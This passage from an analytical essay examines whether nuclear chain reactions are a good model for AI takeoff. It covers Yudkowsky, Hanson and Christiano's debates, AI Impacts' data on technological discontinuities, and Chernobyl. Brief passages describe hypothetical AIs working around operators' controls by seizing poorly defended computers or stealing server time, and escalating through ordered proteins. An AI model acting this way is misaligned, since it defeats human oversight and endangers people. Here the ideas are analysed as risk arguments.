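Yudkowsky also noted that one fission of uranium-235 is much like another, whereas a programmer who has fixed a slow line of code gains nothing by fixing it again and has to invent a new improvement. He concluded that a self-improving AI could not be directly analogous to a uranium heap, in which the reaction grows almost perfectly smoothly at a calculable rate. Still, if improvements triggered further improvements very regularly, one might ignore the details and ask what the AI's average multiplication factor is.

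The average would be useful only if it stayed fairly steady. It did in the Chicago pile, because one generation of neutrons hardly changed the uranium for the next. In AI research, an improvement uses up an available idea but may also make the remaining ones easier to find. An AI's k could start above 1 and fall below it after a few rounds, or do the opposite, so measuring it once would not show where the process would end.

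Yudkowsky used the word "insight" for a discovery that makes many others easier. Newton's calculus, for example, solved a huge range of problems. But nobody could repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful, so an insight can cause a jump in progress without starting a cycle. Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to jump in this way when it became able to work on the theory of AI itself.

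### Loops that ran out

The best evidence in the exchange came from self-improvement loops that had failed to take off. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book that reprints the posts, includes two such cases from Yudkowsky. One is an optimizing compiler, which translates programs into faster machine code and could be run on its own code. If this made the compiler 20% faster, it could find a few more improvements in the same time on the next run, and the total gain would rise to 24%, then 24.8%, and stop at 25%.

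Yudkowsky described this as k below 1. More exactly, k is 0.2, because each gain produces a further gain one-fifth as large, and the formula for a subcritical pile gives the same result:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

His other case was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It solved problems with rules of thumb, and could change both those rules and the rules for changing them. EURISKO became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Yet its improvements triggered too few new ones, and it stopped improving even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. A program's ability to modify itself is therefore not enough for takeoff, just as a lump of uranium does not explode simply because its nuclei can split.

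In December, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) proposed a test for whether a loop is strong. In its example, two people each receive a $10,000 windfall. One buys a $100 bond every year whatever happens, so the windfall doesn't change their long-run earnings. The other invests half of any money they find, so the windfall raises their future income, part of which they also invest.

Yudkowsky then applied the test to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip designers already used computers to design better computers, which looks like a feedback loop. But he guessed that giving Intel's engineers of 2008 the computers of 2018 might have shortened the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen. A reader objected that designers could not simulate current chips on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines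 together, though he invited anyone from the company to correct him. Neither had data to settle the size of the effect.

For a strong loop, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. Doubling the speed of the chips would then double the speed of the engineers. If the first doubling took 18 months, the second would take 9 and the third 4.5, and the total would never pass 36. His equation for this is

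dy/dt = eʸ

where y is the amount of time the engineers have experienced and t is time in the outside world. The solution becomes infinite at a finite date, unlike a chain reaction with constant k, which keeps the same doubling time. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, because physical limits rule out infinite computation and the scenario is unrealistic in other ways. It passes the windfall test, however. Chips from six doublings ahead would speed up the engineers' progress 64-fold.

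Hanson replied that in some loops each factor encourages the next but growth never accelerates. He also called the model "extremely stark", because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, and that a loop could stall for a very long time if one step stopped yielding anything. The equation assumes a strong loop and shows what would follow from it.

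### Hanson's case from economic history

In the posts that open the book, Hanson described how tools can help improve one another in a circle. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the tools may improve together very quickly. But these "storms" of mutual improvement usually end soon. He wrote that no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

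Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave a famous demonstration of the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It saw unusually clearly where computing was heading, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the team had enough of the key ideas, but that tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should escape this problem.

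Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's k was below 1. A computer made his team somewhat better at some tasks, but inventions such as the mouse did not improve themselves, and people still had to do most of the work. This fits what happened, but Yudkowsky inferred the low k from the team's failure to take off, whereas Fermi needed to know a pile's k before it could run out of control.

The two also argued over whether economists had anything to contribute. In his post on the pile, Yudkowsky had written that economists study repeatable production and treat discoveries as coming from outside their models. Hanson and another reader pointed him to endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which new ideas come from activity within the economy. Yudkowsky withdrew the remark and said he was reading the papers.

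Another reader objected that these growth models had produced no numbers anyone could apply to AI, whereas Fermi could calculate from his theory where k would pass 1. Hanson conceded that the models were nowhere near as precise as the theory of fission. He claimed only that they seemed "at least as well thought out and disciplined in contact with reality" as Yudkowsky's theories, and the reader accepted this.

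Hanson was right that economists' models were better tested. Economists had decades of data to check them against, while Yudkowsky had a few examples and no estimate of k for any AI system. But no economy has contained minds that can redesign themselves, so tests on past economies don't show that the models are reliable for such minds.

Even the historical data were uncertain. Michael Vassar, one of the readers, complained that experts' estimates of the population of the Americas in 1491 differed by more than a factor of ten. Hanson replied that a threefold error would hardly matter because, by his estimate, farming had raised growth rates about a hundredfold. That is a fair answer, because a conclusion about a very large change can hold despite a large error, as Frisch and Peierls's did. It supports his claim that growth has jumped before, but it does not show how an AI's growth would compare.

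### Who was Fermi?

In a comment on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a reader named Tyrrell used Yudkowsky's story of the pile against him. Tyrrell described Fermi as the man with a powerful model who made a definite forecast. As he understood the debate, this description fit Hanson, who used established theory to give Yudkowsky's scenario a probability of less than 10%. Tyrrell thought Yudkowsky was more like a bystander who asks how Fermi can trust his theory and suggests that something unforeseen might happen between layers 32 and 33. A critic of Fermi would have had to find the mistake in his calculations, and Tyrrell wanted Yudkowsky to do the same with Hanson's.

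Two readers disputed this reading. One saw no good reason to trust the numbers from Hanson's model, since it assumed a regularity among events that are hard to compare. The other pointed out that Fermi had described a precise mechanism and confirmed its predictions by experiment, while Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical transitions, but added that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical or physical model either. The story of the pile therefore made a sudden takeoff plausible, which Hanson had already allowed for, but did not show that it was likely. Tyrrell agreed that his comparison was not very good.

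Hanson was forecasting from a small reference class, while Yudkowsky had an idea about a mechanism but no measurements to put into it. Fermi, by contrast, had a mechanism, 29 test piles and a daily count from which he could work out how far away the threshold was.

Another commenter divided the disagreement into speed and scope, which the word "foom" combines. By speed he meant whether a mistake would leave time to act. If Hanson was right, AI developers would be like Fermi making a slight error and still having time to push the control rods back in, whereas if Yudkowsky was right, they would be like physicists who had unknowingly built something close to a bomb. Scope meant how capable an AI could eventually become, which the commenter compared to the difference between nuclear and chemical energy. In January 1939 physicists knew how much energy fission released, long before they knew whether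 a chain reaction was possible, but nobody in the AI debate had a figure for speed or scope.

### Three values of k

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to put the dispute into a form that evidence could settle. He asked what return an AI would get from working to improve its own thinking, whether through faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms. He described k, the neutron multiplication factor, as the return on investment for neutrons, and sketched three scenarios for the equivalent in AI.

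In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for it is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, and researchers soon use up the easy discoveries. If an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself, it might gain only log(w), and adding that gain to the work would bring it to log(w + log(w)). With base-10 logarithms and w = 1,000, the gain rises only from 3 to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one copy would, and life would continue mostly as before.

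In the "intelligence combustion" view, k is slightly above 1. World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades through the efforts of intelligent people who reinvest what they gain. On this view, moving from brains to silicon makes no essential difference, and any single AI matters little compared with an economy of seven billion people. AI would gradually speed up growth until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky took that range from a 1998 paper by Hanson. He also attributed the general view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

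However, exponential growth does not by itself show that k is close to 1, because the growth rate also depends on the generation time. An economy growing at 3% a year has a k of 1.03 if each round of reinvestment takes a year, but about 1.8 if each round takes twenty years. Comparing an economy's k with a pile's therefore requires first deciding what counts as one generation in the economy.

In the "intelligence explosion", prompt k is far above 1, as it is in a bomb, for which Yudkowsky gave a figure of about 2.3. He argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improvements in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.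 An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth should be much faster than ours. In a footnote, he calls the evolutionary part of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

Yudkowsky's version adds a counterpart to prompt neutrons that the 2008 post lacked, namely the gains an AI can make without waiting for new chip factories. It could, for example, rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on existing servers. In his scenario, these gains make the AI intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It orders proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors.

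The distinction between prompt and delayed gains also allows for a slower outcome. If prompt gains alone left k below 1, and new factories raised it above 1, AI would still take off, but only as fast as people could build factories. Physicists had a rough figure for the share of delayed neutrons in uranium fission before the pile ran, but nobody had measured what share of AI progress depended on new factories.

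Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intended no argument by analogy, only a simple process to start from. Consistent with this, none of the paper's three arguments relies on uranium. They estimate k from problems in computer science, the world economy and human evolution, none of which is a case of self-improving AI. The arguments therefore use reference classes, although they take the term k from the mechanism of a chain reaction. Yudkowsky wanted to replace them with explicit curves for the returns on investment, which historical evidence could contradict. In the meantime he warned readers not to expect "Fermi-style verdicts", and hoped only to learn whether k was likely to exceed 1.

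### Control rods and motives

Yudkowsky also noted that a heap of uranium will not try to push out a cadmium rod inserted to control the reaction, or rearrange itself so that the rod absorbs fewer neutrons. An AI with its own goals, by contrast, might work around its operators' controls, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers if the operators limited its supply. Economists routinely assume that people and firms will look for ways around obstacles, so he thought an AI's growth was closer to a problem in economics than to one in physics.

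A machine's motives could also slow the loop. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

In either case, an AI's k would depend partly on what the AI was trying to do, and could change when people tried to measure or limit it. Fermi could rely on his neutron counts because the pile behaved the same whether or not anyone measured it.

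## 2014 to 2022: measuring the jump and arguing over whether AI resembles it

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the uranium pile without asking how unusual an advance the atomic bomb was. Researchers began to measure this in 2015 with AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a collection of abrupt technological advances.

### Seven thousand years of progress

The group starts with the past record of a performance measure. A researcher fits a curve to the record, usually an exponential, and finds the date when the curve would have reached the new value. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years between that date and the date the value was actually reached.

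Explosives are compared by their relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of weight of the explosive. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), this factor rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to around 4,500. AI Impacts estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

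Round numbers reproduce this figure well. Suppose gunpowder scored 0.5 in the year 800, and hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb, scored 1.8 in 1942. The factor then grew 3.6-fold in 1,142 years, which means it doubled about every 618 years. Going from 1.8 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 more doublings:

618 × log₂(4,500 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 7,000 years

A forecaster in the early 1940s who trusted this curve would have made the following predictions.

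| Year | Forecast from the trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.81 | 4,500 |
| 1960 | 1.84 | about 5 million |
| about 8900 | 4,500 | – |

The size of the jump in years depends heavily on the curve, but the choice matters little here because every version gives at least thousands of years. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years if it leaves out gunpowder or assumes a linear trend. A straight line through the two points above would take almost 4 million years to reach 4,500.

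The figure of 4,500 is also too low in one respect, because it divides the bomb's yield by the weight of the whole device, while the figures for chemical explosives leave out the casing. The 6 kg of plutonium in the Trinity device produced about 14,500 tons of its yield, or roughly 2.4 million times the energy of the same weight of TNT. Measured that way, the jump would be about 12,600 years.

### No clear gain in cost

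AI Impacts also compared the cost of explosive energy, because some theories of gradual progress apply more to cost than to power per kilogram. Buyers usually care what a result costs but may not care how much the device weighs. The group's estimates are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 |
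| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $111,000 |
| US plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The marginal cost is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist. The average cost also includes the factories and research, spread over the nine bombs America had built by the end of the 1946 tests. On these figures, the bomb was no cheaper than TNT per unit of energy, and building more of the same design would not have changed that.

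The evidence for this is weak. The bomb's marginal cost comes from an anecdote in which Charles Sweeney, the pilot on the Nagasaki mission, told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The price of TNT comes from congressional hearings that AI Impacts dates to 1920 in its text but to a 1918 bill in its notes. Prices rose quickly in those years, so converting from 1918 dollars would raise the cost of TNT to about $14,000 a ton. The TNT price also covers only the explosive material, while the bomb's cost covers much more. AI Impacts found no long record of earlier prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity in cost.

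Cost per ton also leaves out the cost of delivery. Dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken the war's largest bombers around 2,000 flights, compared with one for the atomic bomb, so a government could reasonably have preferred the atomic bomb even at a higher price per ton.

### Two discontinuities

In January 2015 Grace argued that people who cite the bomb as a precedent for AI confuse the jump in a single pile at the critical size with the jump in the power of weapons when people moved from chemical to nuclear energy. She noted that older explosives also work by chain reactions, though chemical ones, so a chain reaction cannot by itself explain the jump in power. The move between two natural energy sources on very different scales explains it better, and she saw "no obvious analog in AI" for that move.

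Grace also considered whether the need for a critical mass had kept weaker nuclear weapons from appearing first. She noted that physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so even steady improvement over that time would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate each year. The behaviour of a single pile could therefore explain only a tiny part of the jump.

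Grace (2015) returned to the subject the next month in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, which compares the energy in different materials. Compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel on her list, releases 142 megajoules per kilogram. Tritium decay, the weakest nuclear source, releases 583,529, about 4,100 times as much, and nothing on the list falls between them.

A large store of energy may bring only a small improvement at first. Jet engines can drive cars much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet cars to beat the record were only slightly faster than their rivals. Similarly, the first nuclear explosive might have used its energy so badly that it was no better than TNT. Grace considered such feeble nuclear weapons "basically out" because a chain reaction needs a certain amount of material, the critical mass, to start, though she called her guesses speculative.

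### Would the jump have been as abrupt without a critical mass?

A reader objected that engineers can make nuclear weapons almost as weak as they like. Plutonium from power reactors tends to start its chain reaction early and blow itself apart, with a yield below a thousand tons of TNT. The American Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, could yield as little as 10 tons.

The reader was right that a critical mass doesn't always cause a large explosion, as Slotin's accident showed. But these weapons are weak only in total yield. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kg, so even at 10 tons it was around 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb weighed nearly 5 tonnes, and splitting a quarter of a gram of its plutonium would have released as much energy as that weight of TNT.

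There was also little reason to build a weak bomb first, because anyone with enough plutonium to do so had already paid most of the cost of a strong one. AI Impacts cites an estimate that 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on building factories and producing fissile material.

If uranium-235 had no critical mass, a single gram could explode, releasing as much energy as about 18 tons of TNT if all of it split. The factories would have produced grams well before kilograms, and the army could have used small charges while it waited for larger ones. Power per kilogram would still have leapt, but the largest nuclear explosion would have grown with the factories' output. The energy gap therefore explains most of the 7,000-year jump, and the critical mass helps explain why the first nuclear weapon could destroy a city.

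Grace's answer is right on a scale of centuries, where a few years of weak bombs would hardly show. But those years could have mattered a great deal to people who wanted a warning, and much of the AI debate is about whether there will be months or years of warning.

A threshold can also cause a jump without any new source of energy. According to Grace's 2020 review, early aeroplanes flew at about the speed of ocean liners, but could not cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. They kept getting faster in the meantime, and the first plane to cross nonstop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Atlantic speed record therefore rose in one jump that reflected 16 years of steady improvement. Anyone tracking speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. This seems a closer model for AI than the move to nuclear energy,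 since an AI might improve steadily at many tasks before it could finish a whole research project alone.

### "One hour earlier"

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over Hanson's side of the debate about takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected slightly weaker AI to precede the most powerful AI and to have effects almost as large.

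Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, in comments that he and Christiano published together with the conversation that followed. He agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier". The piles that physicists had built before that produced hardly any power. He thought that a predecessor could have 95% of a system's technology but less than 10% of its effect. He wrote that no cryptocurrency had carried a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin.

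The history of Chicago Pile-1 mostly supports his point about timing. The crews added about four layers a day, and each of the last layers raised k by about 0.0013, so a day earlier k was only about half a per cent below 1. But Fermi had watched the neutron count climb for two weeks, which gave him clear warning that the pile was nearing criticality, even though it was useless as a source of power.

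In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander described the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, and quoted another of Yudkowsky's replies. Christiano had argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give hugely different results.

They do so only after many generations. At those values, two neutron populations that start equal differ by only about 2% after 10 generations. For AI, 10 generations would take a decade if each system took a year to build its successor. An abrupt takeoff therefore needs either k well above 1 or a very short generation time.

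Alexander doubted that the comparison works at all, because he saw no counterpart in AI to the loss of neutrons. Without such losses, he reasoned, any AI that can keep improving itself is critical in some sense. He imagined Elon Musk with a computer for a brain, studying how to improve it and taking a year to make the first improvement. The second might take longer, because Musk had already made the easiest discoveries, or it might take less time, because he was now slightly smarter.

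If the first improvement took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the last, ten would take about 6.5 years. They would take about 16 years if each took 10% longer instead. The important threshold in this version is where the intervals stop growing and start to shrink, so that progress speeds up. Rising difficulty slows progress roughly as lost neutrons slow the reaction in a pile, so the comparison still holds in a weaker form.

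### "AI will be like nuclear weapons"

Christiano and Yudkowsky then discussed the bomb, in an exchange they published with Cotra as a transcript. Christiano said he expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels or almost any other technology. He took Yudkowsky to be saying, in effect, that "AI will be like nuclear weapons", though he recognized that Yudkowsky would describe his own view differently. Christiano considered the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible, a case in which someone could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage.

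His argument was partly about cost. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, and he thought it would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to significantly improve destruction per dollar. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country with about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He argued that small inventions rarely have large effects at first, and that by the time a technology matters, many people are working on it and its progress becomes smoother.

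Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could as easily have cited the Wright Flyer, the first successful aeroplane, which had no predecessor that flew 80% more slowly. Christiano answered that aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry as they improved.

Yudkowsky also asked whether Christiano would dismiss the bomb. He said it had arguably not changed the outcome of the war or done much that large quantities of conventional weapons could not. He thought someone could surely draw a graph on which it looked like business as usual, especially a graph of destruction per dollar of total spending. AI Impacts' cost figures come close to that. They support Christiano's idea that progress may be smoother in cost than in other measures, but they also support Yudkowsky's complaint that a smooth measure can hide an event people would want to know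 about in advance.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano based his argument on the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky said he worried more about AI than about nuclear weapons because he expected AI to be different from them. Christiano accepted this but complained that it led to no prediction anyone could check soon.

Christiano proposed his own measure, the time a given AI would need to "foom", and guessed that it might halve every year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, a difference of about 13 halvings, so at that rate an AI that needed two years would come about 13 years before one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that the gap must be long.

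For Chicago Pile-1, the equivalent graph had a sharp break. With 56 layers, k was just below 1, and the reaction would never have taken off. One more layer brought the doubling time down to a minute or two. Christiano's graph has no such break because he thought AI was already past that point. In a later conversation, which Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published, he said that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would foom after a little engineering, only much more slowly than humanity had. The threshold that mattered to him was when AI would outpace civilization.

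In chain-reaction terms, Christiano thought k was already above 1 and the generation time was very long but shrinking. Yudkowsky thought the main threshold still lay ahead. Slow, steady progress in 2021 was consistent with both views.

### Physics or base rates

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to the use of history. He imagined an alien who visits Earth in 1800 and announces that "totally new physics" will one day let people build bombs that destroy cities. Someone then asks whether the first such bomb will also ignite the atmosphere. Bensinger argued that the answer depends on how the bomb works, and that we can learn almost nothing about that from records of boats and buildings. By the same reasoning, he argued that a prototype will be worse than later versions of the same thing, but physics does not prevent it from being better than older technologies.

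Rohin Shah, an AI researcher at DeepMind, defended starting from the historical record. If one technology in twenty had made a jump of the relevant kind, then in 1800 he would have given the alien's bomb about a 5% chance of destroying the Earth, even without knowing why such jumps are rare. Learning that the bomb used entirely new physics would be a good reason to move away from 5%. For AI he also started at about 5%, but saw no detail that justified a large change. He asked what in AI corresponds to entirely new physics, and why human-level AI would not just be ordinary AI on a larger scale.

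We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence from such a detail would have to be. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If a detail is ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, the odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. For the probability to reach 90%, the detail would have to be 171 times as common.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller studied the question about the atmosphere, and their work supports Bensinger where the physics is known. They calculated how fast hot air would gain and lose energy, and did not argue from the history of explosives. But they knew which reactions to consider and had measurements for some of them. In 1800 nobody had either, and a base rate would have been one of the few things available. Shah allowed for this by treating his 5% as a starting point that details could change radically.

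Bensinger's main evidence about AI came from humans, whose brains evolved for life in small groups but can do particle physics. He expected some future AI to generalize in the same way. Shah was not convinced that the brain is a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. He agreed with much of what Bensinger said about the bomb, but guessed that AI involved nothing like new physics.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Bensinger undervalued history. He said we might learn little from earlier inventions about how intelligence works, but we could learn how often people make great leaps of insight and whether they tend to exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger replied that in 1800 even a little rough physics would have been more useful than either lesson. That is true for predicting a bomb's yield, but Ngo's lessons are more useful for guessing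 how people will reach a new technology and how many weaker versions they will build first.

### People as gap-fillers

Ngo also gave a reason to expect few sharp thresholds in AI's effects. He argued, in a published conversation with Yudkowsky, that people will always fill in whatever AI cannot yet do, so an AI that can do only half of a job is still useful. He thought culture had changed human life so sharply because our ancestors had no such help, and that they would have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn from another intelligent species.

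No one could fill the gap for early aeroplanes in the same way. If they had been able to land and refuel every hundred miles, they could have crossed the Atlantic years earlier, and the speed record for the crossing would have risen more gradually.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. He too expected businesses to combine human workers with the one thing an early AI did well, which was partly why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass the economy entirely. But he thought complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth path for AI only because they don't yet know how it will develop. Human history had included a strange threshold in culture, so he expected some strange ones in the history of AI too.

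A simple model shows what gap-filling can and cannot smooth. Suppose that AI does a share s of a research project in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

which is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Most of the speed-up comes near the end. The formula has the same form as the one for neutrons in a subcritical pile, and someone could use it in a similar way, by plotting the human hours needed for each result and watching them fall towards zero.

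If the AI's share of the work also takes time, the final stage of the speed-up is more gradual. If AI needs a tenth of the time people would have needed, the total speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, and automating the last 1% of the work makes little difference. Ngo's point is therefore strongest if AI is only moderately faster than people, or if its work has to wait for experiments and computing time. If AI is thousands of times faster, people can smooth the early stages of the speed-up but not the last one.

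Alexander imagined Christiano answering that AI will need only 0.001 hours of human work per breakthrough before it needs none, so the final step won't matter much. In that case the steep part of the curve comes earlier, and how abrupt it looks depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work.

### An argument set in 1870

Because we know that the jump in explosives happened, it is easy to side with people who expected it. Sammy Martin, who had followed these exchanges, tried to remove this hindsight in 2022 with an imaginary dialogue set before the discovery of nuclear physics. In an earlier sketch of the dialogue, two physicists argue in 1870 about whether explosives will ever become abruptly more powerful.

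The gradualist says that the great leap came with gunpowder and dynamite, and that explosives will now get better gradually because many people are making small improvements. The catastrophist replies that something in the Sun releases an overwhelming amount of energy, and that if people ever learn to use it, it would be a strange coincidence if the result were only about as strong as dynamite. The gradualist answers that the Sun is probably just a ball of gas that its own gravity heats as it shrinks, so nobody could use that energy without building a star. The catastrophist objects that, by Lord Kelvin's calculation, gravity could not have kept the Sun shining for as long as the Earth has existed.

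The numbers support the catastrophist's argument. The Sun gives out about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. If it were made of coal, it would have burned out in about 4,000 years, so even in 1870 an ordinary fire could be ruled out. Kelvin thought gravity could supply at most tens of millions of years of sunlight, while many geologists thought the Earth was hundreds of millions of years old. Shining for only 100 million years takes about 130,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT holds.

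But Kelvin concluded that the geologists were wrong. A careful person in 1870 could therefore have doubted either side, and the gradualist in the sketch ends by doubting Kelvin's calculation. The catastrophist could reasonably have believed that a far stronger source of energy probably existed, and that explosives would suddenly become much more powerful if people could release that energy quickly. The Sun was evidence for the energy gap, but it didn't show that a quick release was possible, because it produces thousands of times less power per kilogram than a human body does. It also gave no evidence for a chain reaction or for when the jump would come.

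In the AI debate, human intelligence is what needs explaining, as the Sun was in 1870. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who joined the later conversation with Christiano and colleagues, summed up the two readings. Catastrophists think that evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning, which enabled apes to build spaceships. Gradualists think that human brains merely became good enough to accumulate culture, and that culture explains the rest. Martin pointed out that the catastrophist of 1870 had a calculation showing that familiar sources of energy could not explain the Sun. Nobody has comparable evidence that a larger version of existing AI could not match a human mind, so the case for new physics in 1870 was stronger than the case for its equivalent in AI.

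### Is the bomb a biased example?

Critics of the dialogue objected that Martin had picked nuclear weapons because they were eventually built. Someone in the nineteenth century could have made much the same argument for personal jetpacks or routine trips to Mars, and would have been wrong. Christiano had made a similar complaint when he asked Yudkowsky for an example other than nuclear weapons. Alexander called trading favourable comparisons "reference class tennis", and found that both men did it. Yudkowsky liked to cite the bomb, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans, while Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and world output.

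Martin replied that the reader should ignore the outcome and ask whether each argument was sound given the evidence at the time. That is a fair way to test reasoning, but it cannot show how often such jumps happen. Measuring their frequency requires counting them across technologies that were not chosen for having jumped.

AI Impacts studied 37 trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, among them the first transatlantic telegraph and the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. But the group mostly studied cases that someone had already suggested as likely jumps, so the share for all technologies is probably lower.

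The forecaster Nuño Sempere used a better sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not chosen them for abruptness. After reading about each, he judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample) and guessed that a third of these, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. He warned that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many.

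This is the best reply to the objection because it does not depend on the bomb. Without nuclear weapons, 11 of the other 49 technologies in Sempere's sample still have a big jump. Shah's 5% looks somewhat low for a technology's whole history, though it may be reasonable for a jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI. The objection still counts somewhat against using the bomb to estimate the size of a jump, since a typical jump in these samples is much smaller than the bomb's 7,000 years.

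Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in a typical technology at roughly 10%. He raised it to about 30% for AI and admitted he had no principled method for doing so.

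## 2025: the chain reaction as an argument about safety margins

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", compares making such an AI safe to building space probes and nuclear reactors, work that leaves little room for mistakes.

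In 2008 Yudkowsky used the uranium pile to show how smooth changes can have an abrupt result. In 2025 he and Soares used it to argue that if only a narrow margin separates a working reaction from a disaster, people need to understand the process to stay within that margin.

The book's online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, stresses how few precautions the 1942 experiment had. Arthur Compton did not ask the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse. School dropouts waiting for their military call-up stacked the bricks. The pile had no containment building, and James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly turned white when he found out. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the pile. He knew how k would change, and he stopped far below prompt criticality. They think inspectors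 and rulebooks would have helped little if nobody had understood how the pile worked.

They accept that Fermi could have been wrong. An unknown effect that grew with the reaction might have pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 faster than anyone could throw in cadmium. At 1.02, k's excess over 1 would have been about three times the margin before prompt criticality. Chicago might then have had an exclusion zone. They think this was arguably a risk worth taking in wartime, since it could not have destroyed humanity.

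The comparison with AI rests on the claims that self-reinforcing processes tend to have a dangerous threshold, that the gap between useless and lethal may be tiny, and that AI developers lack the understanding Fermi had.

### Chernobyl

The book's contrasting case is the accident at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The reactor, an RBMK, used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed neutrons, so when some of it turned to steam, more neutrons were left to cause fission, k rose, and the extra fission boiled more water.

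According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the design documents indicated that steam would lower k. Calculations after the accident showed instead that in a core with well-used fuel, losing all the water would raise k by four to five times the share of delayed neutrons. Losing roughly a quarter of the water could therefore take a steady reactor to prompt criticality.

Unit 4 ran at half power for about 11 hours before a planned turbine test, and xenon built up in the core. Power then fell to 30 megawatts of heat, for reasons that remain unclear. The operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which made k even more sensitive to steam. During the test, four of the eight cooling pumps slowed. The operators then triggered an emergency shutdown.

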